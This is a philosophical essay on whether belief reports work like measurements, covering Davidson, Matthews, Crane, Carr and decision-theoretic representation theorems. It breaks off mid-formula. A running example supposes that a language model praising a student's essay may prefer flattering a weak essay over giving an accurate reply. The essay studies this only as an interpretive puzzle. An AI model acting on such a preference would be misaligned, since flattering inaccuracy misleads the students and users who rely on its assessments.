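Philosophers have often held that to believe something is to stand in a relation to a proposition, an abstract object that the believer "grasps". The proposition is meant to settle what the belief is, and the believer's acquaintance with it is meant to explain how she knows what she believes. In the 1989 essay, Davidson argued that no object could do both:

1. A belief report relates the believer to some object. We understand an unlimited number of such reports because we understand the words in them. If "that snow is white" were only an adverb describing how Paul believes, we would have to learn every such adverb separately.
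2. If a person knows what she thinks by being acquainted with this object, she must know which object it is.
3. Every object has endlessly many properties, and in suitable circumstances ignorance of any one of them can count as not knowing which object it is.
4. So people would very often not know what they think. But generally they do.

Davidson kept the first step but gave up the assumption behind the second. A belief report does relate the believer to an object, but only the person making the report has to identify that object. We can say that Sebastian believes that Naples is north of San Francisco even if Sebastian knows no English and has never encountered the sentence we used. Quine thought a cat could believe that food's on, and nobody supposes the cat knows the words. Similarly, a stone can weigh 5 kilograms without having anything to do with the number 5.

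This also helped Davidson with a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's. On a planet called Twin Earth, the lakes and rivers contain "twater", a different substance that looks and tastes like water. A man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth both say "That's water". The first has a belief about water and the second has a belief about twater, though neither could tell the two liquids apart. Each can still know what he believes, unless this requires him to be able to distinguish the thing we use to identify his belief from every other thing. If it doesn't, the man on Earth can know that he believes that what he sees is water, even if his belief depends on facts about his surroundings that he has never discovered.

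The argument leaves open what the believer's internal state is like. Fodor could accept its whole account of how belief reports work and still hold that the state we report is a representation in the brain. But he would need other grounds for that claim, since he couldn't infer from the grammar of a report that the believer has a sentence in the brain.

The comparison also doesn't settle who can have beliefs. Davidson denied that animals have them, although the comparison might seem to allow it, since a believer need not know the sentences we use to measure her beliefs. He thought that nobody can have a belief without the concept of being mistaken, and that this concept comes from communicating with others. Suppes found this unconvincing. When a cat miaows at the door, people say that it thinks it is time for food, and he saw no reason to correct them without a detailed theory that required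 it. He also pointed out that children learn what is safe to crawl over, and act on it, well before they produce single words at about 22 months, and at that age it is hard to credit them with a general concept of truth.

### Wilt and his shadow

Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit would correspond to reinterpreting someone's words without changing anything the interpreter can observe. Davidson took the clearest example of this from Quine's thesis that reference is inscrutable, meaning that nothing settles which things a speaker's words refer to.

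In a simple example, a language has two names, "Wilt" and "Ann", and two predicates, "is tall" and "is taller than". Wilt is tall and Ann is not, and each always has exactly one shadow, which belongs to nobody else. On the usual scheme, "Wilt" refers to Wilt and "is tall" applies to tall things. On the shadow scheme, "Wilt" refers to Wilt's shadow and "is tall" applies to the shadows of tall things. "Is taller than" applies to two shadows when the owner of the first is taller than the owner of the second.

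| Sentence | On the usual scheme, true if and only if | On the shadow scheme, true if and only if | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt is tall | Wilt is tall | Wilt's shadow is the shadow of a tall thing | true |
| Ann is tall | Ann is tall | Ann's shadow is the shadow of a tall thing | false |
| Wilt is taller than Ann | Wilt is taller than Ann | the owner of Wilt's shadow is taller than the owner of Ann's | true |
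| Ann is taller than Wilt | Ann is taller than Wilt | the owner of Ann's shadow is taller than the owner of Wilt's | false |

The truth values on the two schemes have to match. Wilt's shadow is the shadow of a tall thing if and only if Wilt is tall, because it is the shadow of Wilt alone. Sentences built with "not" and "and" match too, because their truth depends only on the truth of the shorter sentences in them. For example, "Wilt is tall and Ann is not tall" is true on both schemes. "Everything is tall" also matches if we let "everything" range over the two shadows instead of the two people, because both shadows belong to tall things if and only if both people are tall. This reasoning doesn't depend on Wilt being tall, so the two schemes would still agree if everyone's height were different. Any sentence that follows from another on one scheme therefore follows from it on the other.

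People also talk about shadows, so a scheme for a richer language can't just replace people with them. It could instead swap each person with his shadow, so that "Wilt" refers to the shadow and "Wilt's shadow" refers to Wilt, and then adjust every predicate to fit. The scheme only has to pair everything with exactly one thing and leave nothing out. In Davidson's version, which uses places, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of cities in Italy, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true.

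The example shows that the truth of every sentence in a language, in every possible situation, does not determine what the words refer to. Mixing the schemes, however, can make a true sentence false. If "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome while "is a city in Italy" keeps its usual meaning, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is false, since that area is in the Tyrrhenian Sea. Davidson compared saying what a word refers to without stating the scheme to giving a temperature without saying whether it is in Fahrenheit or centigrade. We usually leave the scheme unstated because everyone uses the simplest one.

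It also doesn't follow that speakers confuse Rome with the sea. A speaker may protest that he knows he means Rome by "Rome", and Davidson agreed. On either scheme, the speaker's phrases "Rome" and "the area 100 miles south of Rome" refer to different things, and he knows he can't substitute one for the other. But he can explain his word only by using it or other words from the same language. Changing the scheme for the language also changes it for his explanation, so his explanation can't show which scheme is correct.

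The conclusion that nothing settles what a word refers to needs a further premise, that all evidence about meaning concerns whole sentences. Davidson accepted this premise because only sentences have a use in communication. Someone who thinks a name refers to whatever has the right causal relation to our use of it will disagree, since people learned the name "Wilt" from dealing with the man and not with his shadow. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, suggests that experiments in psycholinguistics and neuroscience might also bear on what words mean, though neither the speaker nor an ordinary interpreter has access to them. If so, two schemes could fit the interpreter's evidence equally well even though the experimental evidence favors one of them.

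Even if we accept the premise, the example helps little with the disagreement between A and B. The shadow scheme doesn't change which sentences are true, but A thinks the model has a false belief about the essay and B thinks it has a true one, so permuting references could not turn one interpretation into the other. Davidson did accept that some equally good interpretations differ over which of a speaker's beliefs are true, but he reached those cases by varying the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words together, not by permuting references.

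### Whether the comparison makes beliefs unreal

Pietroski's paper answers an argument that there are no languages, which the philosophers Dorit Bar-On and Mark Risjord had discussed. The premise is that more than one theory could always interpret a person's speech successfully, with no fact of the matter about which theory is correct. The conclusions drawn from it are that there is never a fact of the matter about which language she speaks, and therefore that there are no languages. One might argue similarly that there is no fact about what a person thinks if several incompatible-looking interpretations of her are equally correct.

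Pietroski compares language with temperature. More than one scale can always measure a range of temperatures, and there is no fact about which scale is correct. It doesn't follow that there is no fact about what the temperature is, since two scales may both describe it correctly. Likewise, saying that a speaker speaks language L and also speaks language L* would be a dramatic and possibly misleading way of saying that her single ability has two correct descriptions.

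One might object that we can describe what thermometers measure independently, as the motion of molecules, but have no comparable way to describe meaning. Pietroski agrees that we can't reduce facts about meaning to physical facts, but he doesn't think this is a reason to worry about a choice of notation. Even when we have settled how to describe the molecules, we can still give the temperature on several scales.

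His argument shows that there can be something to describe even when there are many correct descriptions. It doesn't show that any two interpretations of a speaker are related the way Celsius and Fahrenheit are. Pietroski allows that Davidson may have been wrong to think even this weak kind of indeterminacy ever arises.

In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), Davidson made the same point positively. He argued that if we say interpretation is indeterminate, or that there is no fact of the matter about what someone means, we could also say that weight is indeterminate, because we can choose the unit. We don't, because we know what stays the same when we change the scale. "The invariant is the fact of the matter," he wrote, and he thought we could view the contents of people's minds the same way. He also withdrew his earlier argument that the indeterminacy of translation is a reason to think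 no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. If indeterminacy turns up in physics too, it can't explain the difference between them.

John Searle and Fodor both rejected indeterminacy because they thought it would make thoughts unreal. Searle found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of one thought could both be right. According to Davidson, they were still assuming that the thinker grasps the object we use to identify his thought, so that a different object must mean a different thought. He compared this to supposing that the difference between being a yard long and being 36 inches long was a difference in the yardstick.

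Other philosophers accepted the comparison with measurement but drew the instrumentalist conclusion that belief reports are useful tools and do not describe real states. Rogonyan reads both Paul Churchland and Dennett in this way. Churchland, who compared belief reports with measurements in 1979, treated "345 grams" in "It weighs 345 grams" as an adverb describing how the thing weighs, so that we don't need to ask what kind of object 345 grams is. He thought the same was true of the sentence after "believes". Davidson agreed that there are no such objects as weights or beliefs, but he rejected treating these expressions as adverbs. He thought we need the numbers and the sentences, because nobody has explained how we could understand endlessly many reports without them. Referring to a sentence to describe a state doesn't make the state any less real.

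He also insisted on this because he had argued since the 1960s that people's reasons cause their actions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone may have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, and for Davidson the reason she acted on is the one that caused the action. Similarly, heat melts butter on a hot day, and the numbers that describe the heat, 30 in Celsius or 86 in Fahrenheit, play no part in causing it to melt.

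Dennett, who thought of beliefs as patterns in behaviour, abstract in the way that a centre of gravity is abstract, complained that Davidson had made them too real. Davidson replied that abstractions have no causes or effects. Gravity pulls on a chair, not on its centre of gravity, whereas the world changes people's beliefs and those beliefs lead them to act. He added that if Dennett meant that a person has a belief when she or her behaviour exhibits a certain pattern, then people really do exhibit such patterns, so they have beliefs in the full sense.

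Dennett's Brown and Jones make different predictions. Davidson responded that nobody can predict anything from a list of someone's attitudes without a psychological theory, and that people with different theories can derive different predictions from the same list. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Dennett's case. If Brown and Jones share a theory and still make different bets about Ella, the difference must come from the attitudes they ascribe to her. Davidson could say that there are no strict laws of behaviour, so any such bet involves some guesswork. But he hasn't shown that every difference between their bets comes from the guesswork.

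Tim Crane objects to the comparison itself. Believing that there is no beer here and wanting some beer are different states, he says, while "2.2 pounds" and "1 kilogram" pick out the same property of a bag of sugar. Rogonyan answers that Crane has compared two states, when Davidson's comparison concerns two descriptions of one state. This seems right, but Crane's deeper objection is that a proposition helps make a belief the belief it is, as a particular father makes someone that man's son, whereas a number only labels a weight. Rogonyan replies that we could identify the son's place in the family equally well by calling him a first-born, a nephew or an heir. That works only in a family where those descriptions happen to pick out the same person. Whether Crane is right depends on whether we can change the sentence we use to report a belief and still report the same belief, and the comparison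 was supposed to show that we can.

### Where sentences differ from numbers

Davidson admitted one important flaw in the comparison. Two people can agree about the numbers before they measure anything, for example that 20 is greater than 10 and that 10 is half of 20, but they can't agree in advance about their sentences in the same way. To find out whether you and I mean the same thing by "good", I have to interpret you, and interpretation is what we wanted a common standard for. Davidson thought that we should accept this rather than despair. We have no standard for judging the standard, just as nobody can test whether the standard metre bar is really a metre long. Still, if A and B suspect that they are using "believes" differently, they will have to interpret each other, because they have no agreed table to consult.

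Ellis reports that Davidson pointed to another difference in 1974, when he suggested that propositions may be "overdesigned" for describing beliefs. Our sentences draw finer distinctions than exist among the states we use them to describe. We might say of a cat that it thinks that dinner is ready, that there is food in the bowl, or that someone has put the fish out. These sentences differ in meaning, but perhaps nothing in the cat corresponds to the difference. Numbers have surplus features too, but a uniqueness theorem helps us identify which features are surplus. We have no such theorem for sentences, so we can't always tell whether two different reports of a belief disagree.

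Davidson offered the comparison as an analogy. Rogonyan notes that Robert Matthews and Eli Dresner have since treated it as a theory, so they have to say which relations among a person's states our sentences preserve and how much two correct assignments of sentences can differ.

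## Matthews's theory of attitudes as measured states

Robert Matthews, a philosopher at Rutgers University, outlined his theory in the article *The measure of mind* (1994) and developed it in a book of the same title (2007). Davidson had used the comparison with measurement mainly to explain how two different descriptions of a mind can both be right. Matthews also uses it to argue about what sort of thing a belief is. In his survey of such theories, *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), he traces the idea to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Churchland, Hartry Field, Robert Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson began to argue that "believes that it's sunny outside" is a measure predicate, like those we use to state a thing's mass, length or temperature.

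### Sentences in the head

Matthews begins by attacking what he calls the Received View, Fodor's theory that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the role of a belief. If Jones's representation that interest rates will fall played the role of a desire instead, he would want them to fall. On this theory, the representations are sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code with its own grammar, and thinking is a computation that starts from some of these sentences and ends in another sentence or in behaviour.

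In the chapter *Troubles with the Received View*, Matthews examines two arguments for the received view. One is that inner sentences would explain what we already know about attitudes. Suppose Jones believes that house prices rise whenever interest rates fall. If he comes to believe that rates will fall, he will probably conclude that house prices will rise. His beliefs cause one another in the same order as the steps of a valid argument. Engineers can build a computer that derives "q" from "p" and "if p then q" by responding only to the shapes of the symbols. If Jones's brain worked like that, it would explain why his thoughts tend to follow logic.

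Matthews thinks this argument is quite weak, and the comparison with measurement suggests one reason. Numbers add up as weights do on a balance, but nobody explains this by supposing that the things we weigh contain numbers. Perhaps sentences match Jones's beliefs in the same way. A defender of inner sentences can reply that this explains why sentences are good for describing Jones, but not why his states are related in a way that sentences can match. The reply is fair, since something in his brain must lead him to the right conclusions. But several mechanisms might do so, and we can't tell which one he has from the match between his thoughts and logic.

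The other argument for the Received View is that cognitive science presupposes it, so every success of the science supports it. Matthews thinks the view is poorly supported mainly because this evidence largely doesn't exist. The theories either don't assume inner sentences or assume them with little or no empirical reason. His test case is research on language. Linguists describe a speaker's knowledge of her language as a set of rules, and Joan Bresnan and Ronald Kaplan proposed that listeners use the same rules to process speech. But a system can follow a rule without storing a statement of it. A pocket calculator adds correctly because of how its circuits are wired, and it contains no sentence describing how to carry the one.

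Matthews also considers deductive reasoning, which seems a more promising place to look for inner sentences. According to "mental logic" theories, people reason by applying formal rules to sentence-like representations. According to rival theories, they imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true in it. Even if a mental logic theory is right about reasoning, it may not be a theory of belief. A student in an experiment can work out what follows from "All beekeepers are artists" without believing the premise.

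In Dennett's well-known counterexample to the Received View, a programmer remarked that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark usefully described how the program played, but the program contained no line to that effect. Fodor replied that only beliefs that take part in an episode of thinking need their own inner sentences. This deals with the chess program but leaves many beliefs without inner sentences. For example, Jones presumably believed that interest rates are not edible long before the thought crossed his mind.

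None of this shows that inner sentences don't exist. It shows that we need evidence for them beyond the fact that people have beliefs.

### What the grammar of a report shows

The Received View gets some of its appeal from grammar. "Jones believes that interest rates will fall" looks like "Jones owns a house", so it seems to relate Jones to an object, the proposition that interest rates will fall. An inner sentence expressing the proposition would explain how he is related to it. In the 1994 article, Matthews argues that the analogy with measurement casts doubt on this reasoning, since a thing's weight is not a relation to a number. Davies (1999) explains in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement* that a measurement theorist can accept that a belief sentence relates a person to something but deny that the belief itself is a relation with causes and effects.

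Linguistic evidence gives this some support. *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects* (2013) points out that we can rarely replace "that interest rates will fall" with "the proposition that interest rates will fall", although we always could if the clause simply named a proposition. We can say that Jones believes the proposition, but not that he "hopes the proposition" or "thinks the proposition". Measure phrases, such as "150 pounds", are similar. "Jones weighs the same number as Smith" is odd, although "Jones weighs what Smith weighs" is fine. The chapter defends a different theory of attitude reports but accepts that the measurement theory might explain some of these facts.

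The evidence is about English, so it can't establish what beliefs are. Matthews needs it only to show that we can't infer the form of our minds from the form of our sentences.

### What the sentences measure

A theory of measurement has to specify what we measure, what we measure it with, and which relations the mapping preserves. Matthews takes his measuring structure, the representational domain, from natural language. According to *Propositions and Attitudinal Objects*, a sentence in his theory represents three things about a person's state: which other states it entails, its truth conditions, and what it is about. The mapping from states to sentences is a homomorphism, like the mapping from rods to numbers.

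We can study the empirical structure of rods before assigning them numbers, by laying them side by side. Matthews works in the opposite direction, starting from the sentences we use to attribute attitudes. He asks what we use the attributions for, and infers what the attitudes must be like if these sentences are to be an image of them. He has little choice, since people have attributed beliefs for thousands of years and nobody can lay two beliefs side by side. But the method is risky. Someone who inferred the nature of hardness from the Mohs scale would wrongly conclude that minerals are evenly spaced in hardness. Anyone who infers the structure of beliefs from sentences needs a check that doesn't come from those sentences.

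That check has to come from what believers think and do. Matthews concludes that propositional attitudes are aptitudes for thought and behaviour, not mental entities. An aptitude is a readiness to do certain things in certain conditions, as a fragile glass will break if we drop it. Jones's belief shows itself in many more ways. If he wants a cheap mortgage, he will put off fixing the rate. If he owns bonds, he will hold on to them, since bonds gain value when rates fall. If someone asks him about rates and he wants to be helpful, he will say they are going to fall. Each of these actions also depends on what else he believes and wants, so we can't identify the belief with any one of them.

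Matthews applies a "second-order" version of measurement theory, which starts from properties rather than from the particular things that have them. This suits attitudes because most possible beliefs have no believer. Probably nobody has ever believed that interest rates will fall on the third Tuesday of every leap year, but that belief would still conflict with the belief that rates will never fall, and the theory should account for that conflict.

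### What the report says about Jones

We can now ask which features of "Jones believes that interest rates will fall" correspond to facts about Jones. Not every feature of a measurement does. The number in "Jones weighs 150 pounds" is divisible by 3, but this depends on the unit, since his weight in kilograms is about 68, which is not divisible by 3.

When we report that Jones believes interest rates will fall, we attribute to Jones an aptitude with certain causes and effects. Because the belief is about interest rates, news from the central bank is more likely to affect it than news about the weather. The belief is correct if rates fall and mistaken if they don't. It conflicts with believing that rates will stay where they are, and, together with the belief that falling rates push up house prices, it supports believing that house prices will rise. Replacing "believes" with "hopes" in the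 report would attribute a different aptitude.

Other features belong to the sentence. It is in English, it has four words, and it starts with a vowel. In French, the sentence is "Les taux d'intérêt vont baisser", which has none of these features.

It is harder to tell whether the sentence's grammar reflects the structure of Jones's state. "Interest rates will fall" has a part that stands for interest rates and a part that describes what will happen to them. On the Received View, Jones's inner sentence has corresponding parts. On Matthews's theory, we can't infer from the report that Jones's state has such parts, since the division might be a representational artefact. The French sentence has the same two parts, but that doesn't settle the matter. A sentence in any language that we could easily use to report this belief would have them too, and some artefacts, like the extra numbers between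 the lengths of our rods, appear on every scale. We would have to study Jones to find out whether the state has parts.

### A sketch and some proofs

Matthews calls the part of the book that connects aptitudes with sentences an "informal sketch of a representation theorem". To prove the theorem, someone would have to list the relations among aptitudes without relying on the sentences, state the conditions these relations meet, and show that anything meeting those conditions can be mapped into natural language.

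We can prove a much smaller theorem in a few lines. Suppose that some states rationally require others, as the belief that rates will fall sharply requires the belief that they will fall. Every state requires itself, and if a requires b and b requires c, then a requires c. For each state a, let S(a) be the set of all the states that require a. Then:

- a requires b if and only if S(a) is a subset of S(b).

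If a requires b, then every state that requires a also requires b, so S(a) is a subset of S(b). Conversely, a belongs to S(a) because a requires itself. So if S(a) is a subset of S(b), then a belongs to S(b), which means that a requires b.

This is a real representation theorem, but it falls far short of what Matthews needs. It builds the sets out of the states themselves, much as in the trivial theorem that Suppes described, and it doesn't show what any state is about. Its conditions are plausible if "requires" means that one rationally ought to form the further belief, but often false if it means that people in fact form it. Jones may make each inference in a long argument when he considers it on its own and still never reach the conclusion. No assignment of sets could then represent the relation, because "is a subset of" is transitive. The theorem would apply only to an idealised Jones,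 and we would have to explain how the real one resembles him.

In *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, Carr extends a similar scheme to cover what a state is about. She represents a belief by a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. If one state requires another, its set is a subset of the other's, and if two states are incompatible, their sets have no world in common. Sets of numbers or stars could represent these relations too, but possible worlds are more useful because they can also represent causal relations. Carr assigns to each belief the worlds that contain the facts that tend to cause it, and to each desire the worlds that contain the facts it tends to bring about.

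She presents this as a simplification and sets aside the complications of false belief. Jones's belief raises a further difficulty, since a fall in rates next year can't cause him to believe anything today. We could say that the belief and the fall have a common cause, such as the central bank's plans. But then we need a rule for deciding that the belief is about the fall rather than the plans, and the toy theory has none.

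### Dresner's propositions

Eli Dresner applies measurement theory to sentences themselves. Matthews compares a person's states to rods and sentences to the numbers we use to measure them. Dresner instead treats sentences as the things measured. We assign propositions to sentences to keep track of their logical relations, as we assign numbers to rods to keep track of their lengths. Dresner later extended the method to thought and action.

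In 1936, Marshall Stone proved a representation theorem that fits this approach: every Boolean algebra can be represented by sets. A Boolean algebra is a structure whose operations obey the same laws as intersection, union and complement do for sets. The sentences of a language form one under "and", "or" and "not" if they obey classical logic and we treat logically equivalent sentences as one. We can therefore assign each sentence a set so that the relations among the sets match the logical relations among the sentences. But the theorem isn't about anybody's mind, so it doesn't complete Matthews's sketch.

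It also leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the sets. Take the sentences "Rates will fall" and "It will rain". There are four possibilities:

1. Rates fall and it rains.
2. Rates fall and it doesn't rain.
3. It rains and rates don't fall.
4. Neither happens.

We would normally assign {1, 2} to "Rates will fall", {1, 3} to "It will rain" and {1} to the sentence that both will happen. But suppose we swap 2 and 3 throughout. "Rates will fall" now gets {1, 3}, "It will rain" gets {1, 2}, and their conjunction still gets {1}. All the logical relations are the same as before. If we knew only how Jones's beliefs were logically related, we couldn't tell whether he had a view about the economy or the weather.

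Unlike Davidson's shadow scheme, this swap changes the truth conditions of sentences, so someone who knows more about Jones can detect the difference. We can find out whether he checks the sky or the financial pages, and whether he takes an umbrella or puts off fixing his mortgage. If our assignment has to preserve truth conditions, the swap is not admissible.

### When two reports ascribe the same attitude

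A uniqueness theorem for lengths shows that two correct assignments differ only in their unit. Matthews raises the corresponding question for attitudes, which he calls the uniqueness problem, by asking when we have attributed the same attitude. He has no formula like the one for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. If attitudes are aptitudes, two reports ascribe the same attitude when they ascribe the same aptitude, but we still need to know when aptitudes are the same.

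Truth conditions alone don't determine which aptitudes a belief report ascribes. Suppose Jones's mortgage payments depend on a rate called Bank Rate, but he doesn't know this. The reports "Jones believes that Bank Rate will fall" and "Jones believes that the rate behind his mortgage payments will fall" mention the same rate, but only the second would lead us to expect him to budget for lower payments. The logician Gottlob Frege made puzzles of this kind famous with the example of someone who doesn't realise that the morning star is the evening star. In *Elaboration and Explication of the Proposed Measurement-Theoretic Account*, the last chapter of the book, Matthews asks whether his theory can explain them. It can at least explain why we distinguish the two reports, because they ascribe different aptitudes.

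But if every difference in aptitude counted, hardly any two people would share a belief. Jones is ready to say "Interest rates will fall", and his French colleague Jeanne is ready to say "Les taux d'intérêt vont baisser". These are different aptitudes for behaviour, yet we say they believe the same thing. So we must be ignoring some differences, such as language, and counting others, such as whether they expect lower payments.

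When we measure temperature, we decide which relations the numbers must preserve, and the theorem then determines which changes of scale are admissible. Similarly, Matthews's uniqueness problem has no general solution until someone decides which differences between aptitudes the sentences must preserve. Ordinary speakers seem to decide this differently on different occasions. A mortgage adviser will care whether Jones connects Bank Rate with his own payments, but a pollster counting how many people expect a fall in Bank Rate will not. The two may therefore disagree about whether Jones and Smith "believe the same thing" even though they agree about everything each man is ready to do.

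### Crane's objection

Crane thinks the analogy with measurement breaks down at this point. In *An Alleged Analogy Between Numbers and Propositions*, Crane (1990) answers philosophers who hoped to use the analogy to solve a problem about causation. If a belief is a relation to a proposition, and propositions are abstract objects that can't cause anything, it's hard to see how the belief can affect what Jones does. The measurement theorist replies that the proposition only labels Jones's state, and the state causes Jones's actions.

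Crane asks what in a belief report corresponds to the unit of measurement. He suggests that it is a language, since "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" can both label one belief. The unit can't correspond to the kind of attitude, and his beer example was meant to show only that.

But propositions are supposed to be what such sentences have in common, so they don't vary with the language. If Jones's belief had a different proposition, it would be true in different circumstances and would be a different belief. So Crane compares a belief's relation to its proposition with a son's relation to his father. He concludes that beliefs look like genuine relations, and that the problem about causation remains.

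Joseph Melia replied that one belief can have different propositions, at least on two popular theories of what propositions are. On one of them, the proposition that Ann loves Bob is a list containing Ann, Bob and the relation of loving. We could put the relation first or second in the list without changing anything about the believer. Crane (1992), in *Numbers and Propositions*, accepts this but says that it misses the point, because both lists represent the world as being the same way. Choosing between them is like choosing which set to define as the number 3. When we weigh sugar, we still have to choose between kilograms and pounds after we have defined the numbers, but we have no further choice to make about Ann and Bob once we have settled on a list.

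Crane seems to be right about this, but Matthews can accept most of it. Matthews takes his representational domain from natural language, and Crane agrees that different sentences can label one belief. Matthews can also accept that "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" label the same belief only because they have the same truth conditions, which are then an invariant.

Even if a proposition is essential to a belief, as Crane says, it doesn't follow that the belief is a relation to an abstract object, because a state can have a fixed label without being a relation to that label. A spider has eight legs, and since counting has an absolute scale, no change of unit could make the number six. The number 8 is therefore essential to the property of having eight legs. But nobody thinks that the spider is related to the number 8 as a son is to his father, or that we need to explain how the number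 helps cause the spider to walk.

Crane could answer that legs are there to be counted, whereas nothing in Jones obviously has the truth condition that interest rates will fall. He would be right that this needs explaining, but the explanation may involve Jones's relations to central banks, newspapers and other people rather than to a proposition. Crane notes that real relations can have numerical labels too. New York and London are a certain distance apart, whether we give it in miles or kilometres. Jones's belief could likewise be a real relation to things in the world, with a sentence as its label.

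Carr gives a more radical reply. Suppose that Jones is 70 per cent confident that rates will fall. We can describe him as having a credence of 0.7 in the proposition that rates will fall, or as believing the proposition that there is a 70 per cent probability that they will. These two propositions have different truth conditions. Carr argues that if the measurement view of content is correct, there is no psychological difference between the two descriptions, and the theorist can choose how much to put into the proposition and how much into the attitude. Jones's state would then have two labels that even Crane must count as different propositions.

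Carr's argument can't refute Crane, because it assumes the measurement view that he rejects. He could say that the two descriptions ascribe different states, and that any theory that treats them as equivalent is mistaken. But the argument does show how much a measurement theorist can claim. Carr distinguishes cautious versions of the view, on which the comparison with temperature only makes the relation between minds and propositions less mysterious, from bolder ones, on which there are several equally good scales for the mind. She counts Matthews's 1994 article as cautious. Crane's objection does little harm to cautious versions, which don't need anything to correspond to a unit, but it is a serious problem for bolder ones unless their defenders can find cases like Carr's that don't depend on the measurement view.

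The objection bears on the disagreement between interpreters A and B. A says the model believes the essay is good, and B says it believes the essay is weak. If every correct report of a belief preserves its truth conditions, A and B can't both be correctly reporting the same belief, as a French speaker and an English speaker might. They could still be describing the same facts in different notation, but only if the difference between the beliefs they ascribe somehow offset the difference between the desires they ascribe.

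### What the theory requires of a system's insides

Matthews's theory has two parts, which Rutgers' profile of him distinguishes as a measurement-theoretic account of attitude predicates and a dispositionalist account of the attitudes themselves. The account of the predicates requires only that a believer has states with the structure that our sentences represent. Those states could even be inner sentences, if someone found evidence for them. The account of the attitudes adds that having an attitude is a matter of having aptitudes for thought and behaviour.

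In the last chapter of the book, Matthews describes attributions as natural-language representations of internal states that have effects, not of mere patterns in behaviour. Aptitudes can explain things, though a critic might compare such explanations to that of Molière's doctor, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to induce sleep. When we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, we rule out some other explanations, such as that someone hit it with a hammer hard enough to break any glass. We also imply that something about the glass made it easy to break, and leave it to physicists to say what. Similarly, when we report a belief of Jones's, we imply that something in him leads him to put off fixing his mortgage, and leave it to cognitive scientists to say what. Matthews calls this a "minimalist" account of what attitude reports imply about computation.

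These requirements don't exclude language models. A model has internal states that affect what it writes, and the theory doesn't require neurons or a stored sentence. It does require more than the right answer to a question. Suppose a chat model writes that interest rates will fall. If it has the aptitude we ascribe to Jones, it should also advise a borrower who only wants the cheapest loan not to fix her rate yet, allow for lower payments when it drafts her budget, and revise both if we show it that inflation is rising. A program that looked up its replies in a list could give the same answer about interest rates with nothing connecting that answer to its advice about mortgages.

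A model's behaviour also depends heavily on its instructions. If we ask it to write as a gloomy banker, it may predict that rates will rise and give advice to match. Jones might also say in a play that rates will rise, but he won't go home and fix his mortgage rate, because acting the part doesn't change the aptitude we call his belief. To apply Matthews's theory to a language model, interpreters would have to find out whether any of its aptitudes persist when it changes roles.

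## How belief and desire can be traded against each other

A and B could both be right about the model that praised the essay if the difference between the beliefs they ascribe to it cancelled the difference between the desires. We can work out exactly how this happens in decision theory, using representation and uniqueness theorems. These theorems let us derive a person's credences (degrees of belief) and utilities (degrees of desire) from their preferences.

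### Savage's theorem

In the theorem he published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage distinguished states (ways the world might be) from consequences (what the person might end up with). An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. When the model replies to the student, the states might be that the essay is good and that it is weak, and the consequences might be an accurate reply and an inaccurate one. Praising the essay gives an accurate reply if the essay is good and an inaccurate one if it is weak, and criticising it does the reverse.

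By Savage's theorem, if someone's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function p, and a utility function u on an interval scale, such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of an act f is the sum of p(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s.

We can see roughly why p is unique by thinking about bets. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can offer her a prize and let her choose between winning it if it rains and winning it if it snows. If she chooses rain, she presumably thinks rain is more likely, provided the prize is worth the same to her in either weather. If the prize is a pair of snow boots, she may choose snow only because that is when she would want them.

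Savage therefore assumed that the utility of a consequence doesn't vary with the state. Without this assumption, we can infer very little about credences from preferences. Suppose A says the model is 80 per cent confident that the essay is good, and that an accurate reply is worth 1 to it and an inaccurate one 0. Praise then has an expected utility of 0.8 and criticism 0.2. B says the model is only 20 per cent confident that the essay is good, but would much rather flatter a weak essay than insult a good one, so that an accurate reply is worth 4 to it if the essay is good and 0.25 if the essay is weak. Praise then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and criticism 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, as before.

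*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general method. We can replace p with any other probability function q that is above zero wherever p is, provided we multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). In the expected utility calculation, q(s) cancels, so every act gets the same value as before. The two probability functions can even rank the states in opposite orders, as A's and B's do.

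B's numbers satisfy Savage's condition that replacing a worse consequence with a better one should not make an act worse. This condition rules out preferring accuracy to inaccuracy in one state and inaccuracy to accuracy in another. On B's account, the model prefers accuracy in both states, though by different amounts. Savage excludes B's numbers only because he doesn't allow utilities that vary between states in this way.

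The theorem also requires preferences among a great many acts, including some that nobody could perform, because for any consequence there has to be an act that produces it in every state. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson discuss a later version that needs only two such acts, and they object that even this is too many. If someone thinks a meteorite might soon kill everybody, this version requires her to have a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. It seems likely that some people have beliefs or desires without having a preference of this sort.

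### Jeffrey, Bolker and the job applicant

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids impossible acts by dropping the distinction between acts, states and consequences. People have preferences among propositions, according to which they would rather learn to be true. Each proposition X has both a probability P(X) and a utility U(X). If X and Y can't both be true, then

U(X or Y) = (P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y)).

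The utility of "X or Y" is an average of the utilities of X and Y, weighted by their probabilities. Preferences therefore give us some evidence about probabilities. If learning "X or Y" would be almost as welcome as learning the better of the two, the better one is probably the more likely.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for the theory. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, interprets it for philosophers and restates the uniqueness theorem. The input is a preference ordering of propositions, and the output is a probability function and a utility function that fit it. But they are not the only pair that fits. If P and U represent someone's preferences, so do P′ and U′, where

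- P′(X) = P(X)(cU(X) + d);
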